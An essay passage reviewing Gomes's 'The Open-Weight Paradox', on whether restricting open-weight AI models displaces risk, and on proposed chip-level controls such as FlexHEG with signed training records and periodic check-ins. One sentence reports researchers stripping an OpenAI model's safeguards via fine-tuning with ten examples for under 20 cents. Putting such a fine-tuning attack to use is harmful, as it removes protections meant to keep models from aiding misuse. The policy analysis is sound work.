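Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in another work called *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April 2026, that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so published weights are one of their few ways to build AI they control. Gomes expects countries that lose this option to turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where fewer people can see what happens.

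Gomes points out that closed models have the same basic weakness if customers can fine-tune them. Researchers compromised the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own service, using ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because OpenAI still controls the model and can inspect the training examples customers send.

His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These show that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions failed to reduce total use. Civitai's ban sent some users elsewhere, but others may have given up.

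The practical part of the argument is stronger. Gomes suggests pairing restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, so that a hospital or university has a lawful option when a model is unavailable. In the longer term, he wants to put controls into AI chips. One design, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-resistant enclosure and a second processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules. He proposes three rules to start with:

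- Large training runs would produce a signed record of the computing they used.
- The most capable models could run only on verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would check in periodically and lose some of their abilities if they missed a deadline.

The rule against copying is hard to reconcile with open weights, because not everyone can freely download and use a model that runs only on verified installations. The record of training runs is more compatible with open release, and inspectors could use it to learn that a developer was preparing a model large enough to need tests.

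Chips already in use would remain outside the system for years. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, which allowed a transition while new production met stricter standards. But a published model does not wear out as old refrigerators did, and people could go on running it on old chips or an ordinary laptop. Chip controls also need the cooperation of a few manufacturers, mainly Nvidia and TSMC. China is already replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, so Chinese developers could avoid the controls unless Beijing agreed to the same ones.
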